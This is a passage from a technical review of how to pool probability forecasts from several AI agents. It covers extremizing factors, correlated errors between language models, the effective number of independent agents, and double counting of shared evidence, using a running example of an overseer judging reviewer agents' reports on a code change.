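If $q$ were calibrated, the left side would be zero, so the agents could never disagree. When they disagree, the right side is positive, and outcomes vary more strongly with $q$ than they would with a calibrated forecast. The best straight-line correction multiplies the distance between $q$ and the base rate by 1 plus the ratio of this gap to the variance of $q$. In the example, the gap is 0.0288 and the variance is 0.0612, so the multiplier is 1.47, which moves the average from 0.8 to the right answer, 0.94.

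Satopää and Ungar (2015) criticize averaging more strongly, showing that a weighted average of different forecasts isn't consistent with any set of information about the outcome, even if each forecast is. They conclude that the average should move away from the base rate. To correct the average, Ranjan and Gneiting pass it through a curve taken from the beta distribution.

None of this applies directly to overconfident agents. Their overconfidence can offset the underconfidence that averaging introduces, or outweigh it and leave the average overconfident.

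### One scale for the pooling rules

Most extremizing formulas multiply the average log-odds by a factor $d$:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = d \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{log-odds}(p_i)$$

A factor of 1 gives the logarithmic pool. A factor of $n$, the number of agents, gives the multiplicative pool. Extremizing usually means choosing something in between. For the three reviewers who each report 0.8 that a change is safe, the choice has these effects:

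| Factor | Pooled odds | Probability that the change is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic pool) | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| √3, or about 1.73 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 (multiplicative pool) | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |

The overseer's threshold of 0.95 requires a factor of at least 2.12.

If the agents are calibrated and the prior odds are even, the right factor depends on how much separate information they hold. It is 1 for three reports based on the same test and 3 for three reports based on three different tests. Wu's discount for sources with a common origin corresponds to a factor of $n/(1+\rho(n-1))$. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between language models, which would give three models a factor of only about 1.2.

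The right factor also depends on how the agents express their beliefs. If every agent hedges and reports only half the log-odds its evidence justifies, the overseer should double the factor, even with a single agent. Three hedging agents that read the same test need a factor of 2, and so do two calibrated agents that ran separate tests. The overseer therefore can't tell from a factor fitted to past results alone whether the agents had separate evidence or hedged.

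The formula above also moves every forecast away from 1/2, which is wrong if the event is rare. The paper *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that, more precisely, the average should move away from the prior probability. On the log-odds scale, this means

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ell_0 + d\,(\bar\ell - \ell_0)$$

where $\ell_0$ is the log-odds of the prior and $\bar\ell$ the average log-odds of the reports. For the two monitors that each reported a 20% chance of harm, a factor of 2 applied around 1/2 gives the uncorrected product's 6%, while the same factor applied around the 1% base rate gives the corrected 86%. An overseer who extremizes warnings about rare failures without allowing for the base rate will therefore tend to suppress them.

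### What the human forecasting tournaments found

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world events, and the researchers scored these forecasts once the outcomes were known.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that averaged forecasts were more accurate when moved closer to 0 or 1. One reason they give is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster gets this right, another makes the odds four times too high, and a third makes them four times too low. They report 0.95, 0.987 and 0.826, which average 0.92. Both errors change the odds by a factor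 of four, but the low report lowers the average more than the high one raises it. The median and the logarithmic pool both stay at 0.95.

Their other reason, as in the two-test example, is that each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the information. The group has more of it, so it can be more confident.

More recent survey data fits the first reason. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts from the general public with those from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Both groups answered 498 questions from ForecastBench, a set of yes/no questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. Each question had about 49 answers from the public and about eight from superforecasters. For the public, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the average 0.159. For the superforecasters, the scores were 0.111 and 0.112,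 a difference of only 0.001. One would expect the larger gap for the public if its individual forecasts are noisier.

Satopää and colleagues (2014) built a statistical model of extremizing, using data from more than 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical events. In their model, each forecaster reports the right log-odds shrunk by a common factor, plus some random error. Averaging the log-odds removes most of the random error, and multiplying by a fitted factor undoes the shrinkage. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review of such methods, this rule had better Brier scores than the average, the median, the logarithmic pool and a version of Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed pool, even though the real forecasts didn't follow the distribution the model assumed. In another 2014 paper, Satopää and colleagues credit Mellers and colleagues with showing that extremizing improved averaged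 forecasts of international events.

The tournament evidence supports a factor above 1 but no particular value. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an online forum post, reports that the best factors in Satopää and colleagues' data ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. A pooled probability of 0.8 becomes 0.83 at the low end and 0.996 at the high end. The post mentions the worry that choosing the factor adds a degree of freedom, so an analyst who picks it after seeing the outcomes can make extremizing look better than it is.

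### Choosing a pool without knowing what the agents know

An overseer with no record from which to fit a factor can instead choose the pool with the best guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden associate each proper scoring rule with a pool. Of the two standard rules, the Brier score gives the linear pool and the logarithmic score gives the logarithmic pool, which are also the two standard pools.

The matching pool guarantees the largest possible improvement over picking one agent at random. Take reports of 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A randomly picked agent gets 0.04 or 0.64, an average of 0.34. The linear pool is therefore better by 0.09 whether the answer turns out to be yes or no. In general, for the Brier score,

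$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac1n\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

so the gain is exactly the spread of the reports. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that any other pool would do worse than this for at least one outcome. They also show that the score of a matching pool is a concave function of the agents' weights. If the scores are bounded, an algorithm can therefore learn the weights as results come in, and its average loss per question approaches that of the best fixed weights.

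This guarantee requires no assumption about the agents' evidence, but it is weak. Three reports of 0.8 have no spread, so the guaranteed gain is zero and the pooled forecast stays at 0.8. To justify more confidence, the overseer has to assume something about how the agents' evidence is related.

In a later paper, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden assume that the aggregator knows the prior and that the agents' evidence has diminishing returns, meaning each agent's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the others'. Under these conditions, averaging the reports and moving the average away from the prior gives a much better worst-case guarantee than averaging alone. They recommend multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a factor that approaches √3 for large groups.

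The three reviewers show why an intermediate factor makes sense. The table gives the extra logarithmic penalty, relative to the right probability, when all three report 0.8:

| Factor | If all three read one test | If each ran a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.165 |
| √3 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0 |

A factor of 3 is about twice as costly when it is wrong as a factor of 1, and √3 is never very costly.

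But these assumptions can fail for AI agents. The connector problem has the opposite of diminishing returns, because knowing which connector the customer ordered is useless until one also knows which type the warehouse delivered. The theorem is also about moving an average probability away from a known prior, while most people who use √3 multiply the log-odds by it, which moves the forecast away from 1/2, so for them it is a rule of thumb with some theoretical support.

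Other assumptions lead to a smaller adjustment. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule by Chen and colleagues for combining two forecasts when neither the prior nor the structure of the evidence is known. The rule adds the two log-odds and multiplies the sum by 0.56, which is the same as multiplying their average by 1.12.

### Does pooling AI forecasts help?

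Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) showed early on that a crowd of language models could forecast about as well as a crowd of people. They compared the median forecast of 12 models with the pooled forecasts of 925 people on 31 questions from a three-month tournament, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. With so few questions, they could have missed a fairly large difference. They also found that averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than showing the human forecast to the models.

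Since then, researchers have given the models search tools and tested them on many more questions. Alur and colleagues built a system in which a language model searches the news, decides what to look up next, and then reports a probability. They ran it ten times on each of the 498 ForecastBench questions. Averaging the ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and taking the median worked about equally well. On a larger set of questions from prediction markets, most of the gain came from the first five runs.

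Multiplying the log-odds of the average by √3 then improved the score to 0.1076. On this benchmark, extremizing helped more than averaging did. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues chose not to use 2.27, to avoid fitting the factor to the benchmark. When they fitted the correction on an older set of questions instead, the score was 0.1104, so a bit more than half of the gain remained.

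A year later, researchers from the same laboratory and MIT got a different result. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used GPT-5.1 with a search tool on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. Averaging ten runs helped again, but the factor of √3 made the forecasts slightly worse:

| Source | Adjustment | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
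| Alur and colleagues | Average ten runs | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Alur and colleagues | Multiply the average's log-odds by √3 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Average ten runs | 0.1517 | 0.1417 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Multiply a single run's log-odds by √3 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |

The two extremizing results don't clearly contradict each other, because Yuan and colleagues applied the factor to single runs. (One passage describes the input as an average of several runs, but the starting score it gives is the single-run score.) Random error makes some single forecasts too extreme, and averaging removes much of that error, so an average can need extremizing even when the individual forecasts don't. The two results also came from different models and questions, and Yuan and colleagues don't report the effect of applying √3 to their ten-run average.

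They do report that extremizing has the side effect of making the forecasts less consistent. They also asked the system for the probability that each event would not happen, and the two answers should add up to 1. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error in this sum by 76%, while extremizing raised it by 61%. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to both an event and its opposite, extremizing by a factor of √3 turns both into 0.67.

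### Mixing models or repeating one

Repeated runs of one model share its training, so they should contain less separate information than runs of different models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. They scored every way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

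Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

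Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Wisdom of the Machines* for a different task, estimating weights and prices from pictures. Combining single answers from three models did at least as well as sampling one model repeatedly at different levels of randomness. More randomness made the answers more varied but didn't make the combined estimate more accurate.

Mixing models doesn't always help. Peng and colleagues studied 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench. A plain average was at least as accurate as both members in 66% of pairs, and the logarithmic pool in 61%. Learning a separate weight for each model from past questions raised these figures to 96% for the linear pool and 91% for the log-odds version. Teams of four or five models were no more likely than teams of three to match the strongest model in their group.

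These learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can extremize the pool or pull it back as well as favour the better model. A linear pool whose weights add up to less than 1 lowers every forecast, which helps if the models overestimate how often events happen. The log-odds version can only move forecasts towards or away from 1/2, which might explain some of the linear pool's advantage. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating the individual models doesn't generally account for the gains. However, they split the data at random by subquestion, so related subquestions about the same events could appear in both training and testing, which may make the learned pools look more accurate than they are.

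### Are pools of AI forecasts too cautious?

Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge too much. In their experience, a model often reports about 0.6 when 0.85 would be right, or gives a certain outcome only 0.95 because "unexpected things might happen". They suspect that training on human feedback causes this. If they are right, even an average of repeated runs of one model needs extremizing, because the extremizing factor mostly corrects the hedging and doesn't depend much on the runs having separate evidence. Mixing models would strengthen the case for a higher factor.

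But language models sometimes give confident forecasts when they have very little relevant information. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, without search tools, about 94 prediction-market questions that were resolved after the models' training data ended. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the logarithmic pool did worse still. All three did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The average picked the right side only 51% of the time, so moving it closer to 0 or 1 by any factor above 1 would almost certainly have worsened its score.

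Douven's best method, a logistic regression trained on 160 older questions, scored 0.241, barely better than a coin flip. Its improvement over the average came mostly from a few questions. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the pooled forecast. The size of a model's weight was related more to how much its errors differed from the other models' errors than to its accuracy.

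Search probably explains much of the contrast with Alur and colleagues' results. On 64 live prediction-market questions, their system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. A model may be underconfident when it has read the relevant news, but it can be far too confident when it hasn't. The small models in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment were also overconfident on factual questions. Agents reviewing code could err in either direction, depending on whether they run tests or just read the code.

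Shared training is the main reason to distrust an extremizing factor borrowed from human tournaments. Thousands of volunteers read different newspapers and know about different countries, whereas ten runs of one model may find the same article and misread it in the same way. Extremizing then makes the shared mistake look more certain. Mixing models reduces this risk only if their errors differ, and Aitchison and colleagues' results suggest that the errors of many leading models don't. After a debate, the case for a high factor is weaker still, because each agent's report already reflects some of the others' evidence.

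An overseer can also learn little from the benchmark gains about very confident reports. Alur and colleagues found that most of the improvement from extremizing came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. Moving a correct forecast from 0.995 to 0.999 improves its Brier score by only 0.000024, so an extremizing factor can improve the average score while making the highest probabilities unreliable. Aitchison and colleagues' system instead lowers any pooled forecast above 0.95 to 0.95 and raises any below 0.05 to 0.05.

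The evidence therefore supports averaging several runs or models much more strongly than any particular factor. An overseer who wants to extremize should fit the factor to the same team's pooled reports on similar questions, then check it on cases not used in the fitting. Without such a record, a factor of 1 is safer when a false approval does much more harm than a delay. For the three reviewers, a factor of √3 gives 0.92, so the overseer holds the change back. The factor that worked best for Alur and colleagues' system, 2.27, gives 0.96, so the overseer approves it.

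## How do shared errors turn agreement among AI agents into overconfidence?

The right extremizing factor depends on how much separate evidence the agents have, and agents that tend to make the same mistakes have less of it than the same number of independent agents. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would provide as much information as a set of dependent ones. The equivalent number is smaller than the size of the set, and additional dependent sources can soon add almost no information.

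### How many independent agents is a team worth?

Suppose $n$ agents estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each error has variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. To get the variance of the average's error, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $v$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rv$, so

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = \frac{v\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

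The average of $m$ independent estimates has variance $v/m$. Setting these two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of agents:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), give the formula in this form and credit it to Clemen and Winkler. As the team grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$:

| Error correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
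|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Averaging more agents can reduce the error only so far, because each agent's error has a part that all the agents share, with variance $rv$, and a part of its own, with variance $(1-r)v$. Averaging shrinks the individual parts towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. At a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the average of a hundred agents is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

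Human experts' judgments can also be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu mention 13 *Time* magazine managers and salespeople whose forecasts of annual page sales had an average correlation of 0.60. They also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 among experts in medicine, economics and sports. But these are correlations between judgments, and the formula needs the correlation between errors. Two perfect experts' judgments would have a correlation of 1 even though neither ever made an error.

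### Averaging keeps a shared error, and multiplying compounds it

Suppose 16 agents each make errors with a standard deviation of 10, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging their estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 7.3, whereas it would fall to 2.5 if the errors were independent. The result becomes overconfident when someone assumes the errors are independent and reports 2.5 as the uncertainty. A 95% interval calculated that way would contain the true value only about half the time.

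The same distinction applies to probabilities. If three reviewers read the same test and each report 0.8 that a change is safe, they will all be wrong 20% of the time, as the linear pool's 0.8 correctly implies. The multiplicative pool's 0.985 implies an error rate of 1.5%, about a thirteenth of the true rate. With ten such reviewers, the multiplicative pool would give odds of more than a million to one that the change is safe, although the error rate would still be 20%.

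An average can't be more confident than the most confident agent, but it can still be overconfident if the agents are. If each agent reports 0.95 and they are all right on the same 80% of questions, the average stays at 0.95 however many agents are added. Multiplying their probabilities instead makes the overconfidence worse with each added agent.

When the agents' errors are partly shared, the pooled log-odds should be the average log-odds times the effective number of agents, if the errors are roughly normal and each report is calibrated. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number never exceeds 2. However many reviewers report 0.8, the pooled odds should then be at most 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and the overseer in the running example requires more than 0.95. If the correlation is above about 0.47, no number of such reports is enough to approve the change.

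### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

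Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more likely to make the same errors. So were more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A builder who picks the best model from each of several companies therefore gets a team whose models make fewer errors but are more likely to make the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, because good models would agree on the right answer and the benchmark would mark them all wrong.

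Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which they usually aren't. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible.

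If every model gives the same wrong answer, an overseer faces a shared error whatever the reason. The correction is more useful for choosing a team, because it shows which pairs share more errors than the questions alone would explain. Tieman and Markou compared the models' answers to open-ended prompts and found that differences in text structure, measured with a file-compression program, predicted fewer shared errors, while differences in meaning didn't. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar structure and 0.086 for the least similar. The overall relationship was modest, so testing a team on questions with known answers is a better guide than comparing how its members write.

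### What shared errors do to a vote

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) shows most directly how shared errors affect confidence. Three models judged whether 1,189 events had happened, using the same search results. (The text names them as GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, but the tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 Nano.) Their error correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. At the average correlation of about 0.6, by the formula, the three models are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent ones.

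| | If errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a majority vote | About 91% | 82.9% |
| Questions on which all three agree | 56% | 82% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 99% | 88.3% |

The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, so voting hardly helped. The last row matters more for an overseer, because someone who assumed independence would expect about 1% of unanimous answers to be wrong, when nearly 12% were. The models submitted only votes, so this overconfidence can arise without anyone sharing probabilities.

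Kota gives examples of two causes of shared errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. None of the ten search results mentioned him, so all three models wrongly answered no. Better or more varied models would probably not have helped, because the evidence was missing. Another question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three models worked out from the search results that the cuts would be about $825 billion, but still answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. In that case, the models shared a way of interpreting the evidence. The correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 combine the effects of both causes.

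*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

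That is too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was nearly ten percentage points more accurate than picking a model at random, which would average about 74.6%. The best model did beat the vote, but an overseer would have to know in advance which model that was. Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. But this is almost no evidence of what the group knows, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

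### A correlation of 0.77 that doesn't measure shared mistakes

The highest reported correlation between models' errors, an average of 0.77, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro asked three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions, and concludes that they act as a single oracle with some noise. But the effective-number formula doesn't apply to this kind of correlation, so the three models may well be worth more than the 1.2 independent models the formula implies.

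Spiro defines an error as the reported probability minus the outcome, $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The error therefore includes the randomness of the outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50% have errors of −0.5 whenever the event happens and +0.5 whenever it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of 1, even if every question is a coin flip and 50% is the best possible forecast.

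The problem also affects forecasters with useful and entirely separate evidence. For example, two agents might each run their own 80% accurate test on code changes, half of which are safe, and report a probability of 0.8 or 0.2.

1. If the change is safe, an agent's error is −0.2 when its test is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, which averages −0.32. If the change is unsafe, the average is +0.32.
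2. The tests are independent once we know whether the change is safe, so the covariance of the two errors is $0.32^2 = 0.1024$.
3. The variance of each error is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$.
4. The correlation is therefore 0.1024 / 0.16 = 0.64.

For tests with accuracy $a$, the same steps give a correlation of $4a(1-a)$. With 70% accurate tests, that is 0.84, higher than the 0.77 Spiro found. Yet multiplying these agents' probabilities is exactly right, because their evidence is conditionally independent. Measuring how much evidence forecasters share requires calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. For the two agents with separate tests, both correlations are zero. Kota's measure avoids this problem because it records only whether an answer was right, and agents with separate tests would make uncorrelated errors.

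Spiro's data contain some evidence of a shared mistake. On average, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance over 568 questions. Averaging the models' forecasts would leave most of that bias in place. The models might also have seen some of the outcomes in training, since the questions go back to 2019. When Spiro dropped the 27% of questions where this seemed likely, the correlation barely changed.

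### Repetition and corroboration can look identical

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant pretends to be many. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies the idea to evidence. Let $\Theta$ be the truth the overseer wants to know, $R$ the reports it already has and $Z$ a new report. The new report is an epistemic Sybil if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

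The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $Z$ would reduce the uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already knows $R$. A report can meet this definition even if a different model wrote it in different words and nobody meant to deceive. For example, an agent produces an epistemic Sybil when it summarizes another agent's summary without adding any information.

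Blackwell's theorem limits what rereading the same evidence can add, a limit Bara calls a no-minting principle. Later reports can still be useful, because the first may have missed or misread something.

Can an overseer recognize repetition by examining the reports? Bara proves that in general it can't. Suppose two reports each have a 70% chance of being right, the prior odds are even, and both say "yes". If one is a copy of the other, the probability of "yes" is 0.70. If they are independent, it is

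$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.845$$

The overseer sees the same two reports in both situations, so it has to give the same answer. That answer will be off by at least 0.072, half the gap, in one of them, even though the overseer knows exactly how reliable each report is.

An overseer can still do something sensible if it has some idea how often agents copy each other. For the three reviewers who each report 0.8, suppose there was an even chance beforehand that they all read one test rather than running separate ones. The probability that the change is safe is then

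$$\frac{0.8 + 0.8^3}{0.8 + 0.8^3 + 0.2 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.86$$

This is closer to 0.80 than to 0.985 because reviewers who share a test always agree, so their agreement makes a shared test more likely. For the result to exceed 0.95, the overseer must have put the chance of a shared test below about 11% before seeing the reports.

### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small Claude model. The model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies, so the answers couldn't have come from its training. Each memo stated one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. The total implied by the memo differed randomly from the company's true revenue, so even a perfect reading would leave some error.

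In Bara's model of this task, the memo's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and each reading adds an error with variance $\nu^2$. If the reading errors are independent, the average of $m$ reports has variance

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}$$

More reports reduce the reading error but not the memo's own error. With $\rho = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$, this model gives the same effective number as Clemen and Winkler's formula, and it shows that Wu's discount for sources with a common origin is exact for errors of this kind.

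For 300 companies, Bara combined between 1 and 32 reports on the same memo and calculated a 95% interval for the true revenue. Intervals calculated as if the reports were independent contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% with 32. Averaging 32 reports reduced the typical error only from about 96 to 87, while the assumption of independence implied an error of about 16.

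Next, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them:

| Method | 16 reports on one memo | 16 reports on 16 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all reports as independent | 40.0% | 92.7% |
| Allows for reports on the same memo | 86.0% | 92.7% |

The percentages show how often the 95% interval contained the true revenue. Treating the reports as independent made the interval miss far too often with one memo but did no harm with 16, although the number of reports was the same.

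Allowing for the shared memo didn't fully solve the problem, because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. Its errors across readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.72. By these estimates, the memo's own error means that any number of readings is worth at most about three independent reports, and the repeated misreadings lower this limit to about 1.2. When Bara accounted for the correlation between reading errors, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time at every number of reports. He added this correction only after seeing the simpler method fail, but he estimated the correlation from 100 other companies.

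A common defence is to group similar reports and count each group once. To test this, Bara took sets of four reports and replaced the written explanations with standard texts, leaving the estimates unchanged. A program then grouped the explanations by similarity. The number of groups changed by 1.43 on average when the variety of wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of memos behind the reports went from one to four. The program wrongly merged 62% of pairs that were based on different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that were based on the same memo but had varied wording.

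This experiment shows that wording can mislead such a program, but not how often it would with ordinary reports, because the explanations were artificial and didn't depend on what the memos said. In practice, an explanation that mentions a particular test or document might well reveal its source. All of Bara's results also come from one small model and one type of task.

### What a record of sources can show

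If the reports don't reveal where the evidence came from, the system has to record the sources. For code reviewers, this record could list the files each agent read, the tests it ran and the other agents' messages it saw. The list would show whether the three reviewers relied on one test run or on separate ones. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies this problem in a Bayesian model of experts who share information. Evidence is easier to trace in AI systems than in panels of human experts, because software can log every document and message an agent receives.

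But a log only shows that two agents used the same source, not how much that will make their errors overlap. The memo experiments needed measurements of both the memo's error and the model's reading errors. With 100 past cases, Bara could estimate these, but the builder of a new team usually can't.

A log can also omit a common source. Two datasets may come from the same population, and two articles may rely on the same interview without mentioning it. If an overseer gives more weight to independent reports, agents or the people who run them have a reason to hide what they copied.

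Training is another source that ordinary logs leave out. Bara notes that a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it or add to it from what it learned in training. The paraphrase can then contain new information, or a false belief that the model shares with others trained on similar text. Two reviewers who read entirely different files may make the same mistake about how a programming language handles dates. In the memo experiment, errors on different memos mostly cancelled, but the task was arithmetic about invented companies. The three models that misjudged the Medicaid question shared a way of interpreting evidence that could also affect their answers to questions with different sources.

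The record should therefore include which model each agent runs on, and an overseer should treat different files as necessary but not sufficient for independence. If the overseer knows that the agents' errors overlap but not by how much, averaging their reports is the cautious choice. Discussion makes the record harder to use, because after a few rounds each agent's report depends on every agent's evidence.

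### Should an agent count each source only once?

Sometimes a language model combines the evidence itself, for example when it reads several reports and writes a conclusion. A common precaution is to tell it to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on problems where the right answer could be calculated exactly.

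Shao and colleagues gave each model problems with a hidden yes/no answer and two sources, each of which produced three reports. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). To do this, they randomly made each source right or wrong, then randomly flipped its answer in some of the reports. The prompt stated all these probabilities, the prior and which report came from which source, so it contained enough information to calculate the exact probability of "yes". They scored each model by the squared difference between its answer and that probability, which is how much worse its expected Brier score was than the best possible one.

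The instruction was for the model to use only the earliest report from each source. This is right when the reports are copies, but it discards good evidence when they aren't. Suppose the prior is even, all six reports say "yes" and their errors are independent. The correct odds are $(0.65/0.35)^6$, or 41 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98. Counting each source once leaves only two reports and a probability of 0.78.

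The table shows how the effect of the instruction depended on the correlation. A positive change means that the model's answers moved closer to the exact probability:

| Correlation within a source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What three agreeing reports are worth, in independent reports | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Weight that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them without the instruction | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
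| Change for Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| Change for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |

The effective-number formula gives 1.9 and 1.4 for the middle columns, slightly more than the exact values of 1.7 and 1.3. The formula is only approximate for yes/no reports, but it is fairly accurate here.

Opus and Sol gave almost exactly the right answers without any instruction. When told to count each source once, they followed that rule perfectly, and their answers got worse wherever the rule was wrong. With independent reports, they lost 0.044, about a third of the Brier score that even a perfect reasoner would get.

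Without the instruction, Haiku double counted, treating three copies of one report almost like three separate pieces of evidence. Two open models gave three copies even more weight, equal to 3.4 and 5.5 reports. For a model that double counts, the instruction helps when the reports are nearly copies and hurts when they are nearly independent. Haiku followed the instruction about equally well in both cases, so the difference came from whether the instruction was right for the reports.

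GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault, usually staying close to the prior and giving the reports too little weight. With independent reports, the instruction improved its answers by 0.014, even though the rule discards two-thirds of the evidence. Luna rarely gave the answer the rule implied, but the instruction moved it away from the prior in the right direction often enough to help.

Whether an agent follows an instruction about evidence is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction is good. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which said that copies add nothing, other reports from the same source add something, and the model should avoid overcounting and undercounting. This note almost never made the four commercial models worse, but when the reports were copies, it improved Haiku's answers by only 0.003 instead of 0.030.

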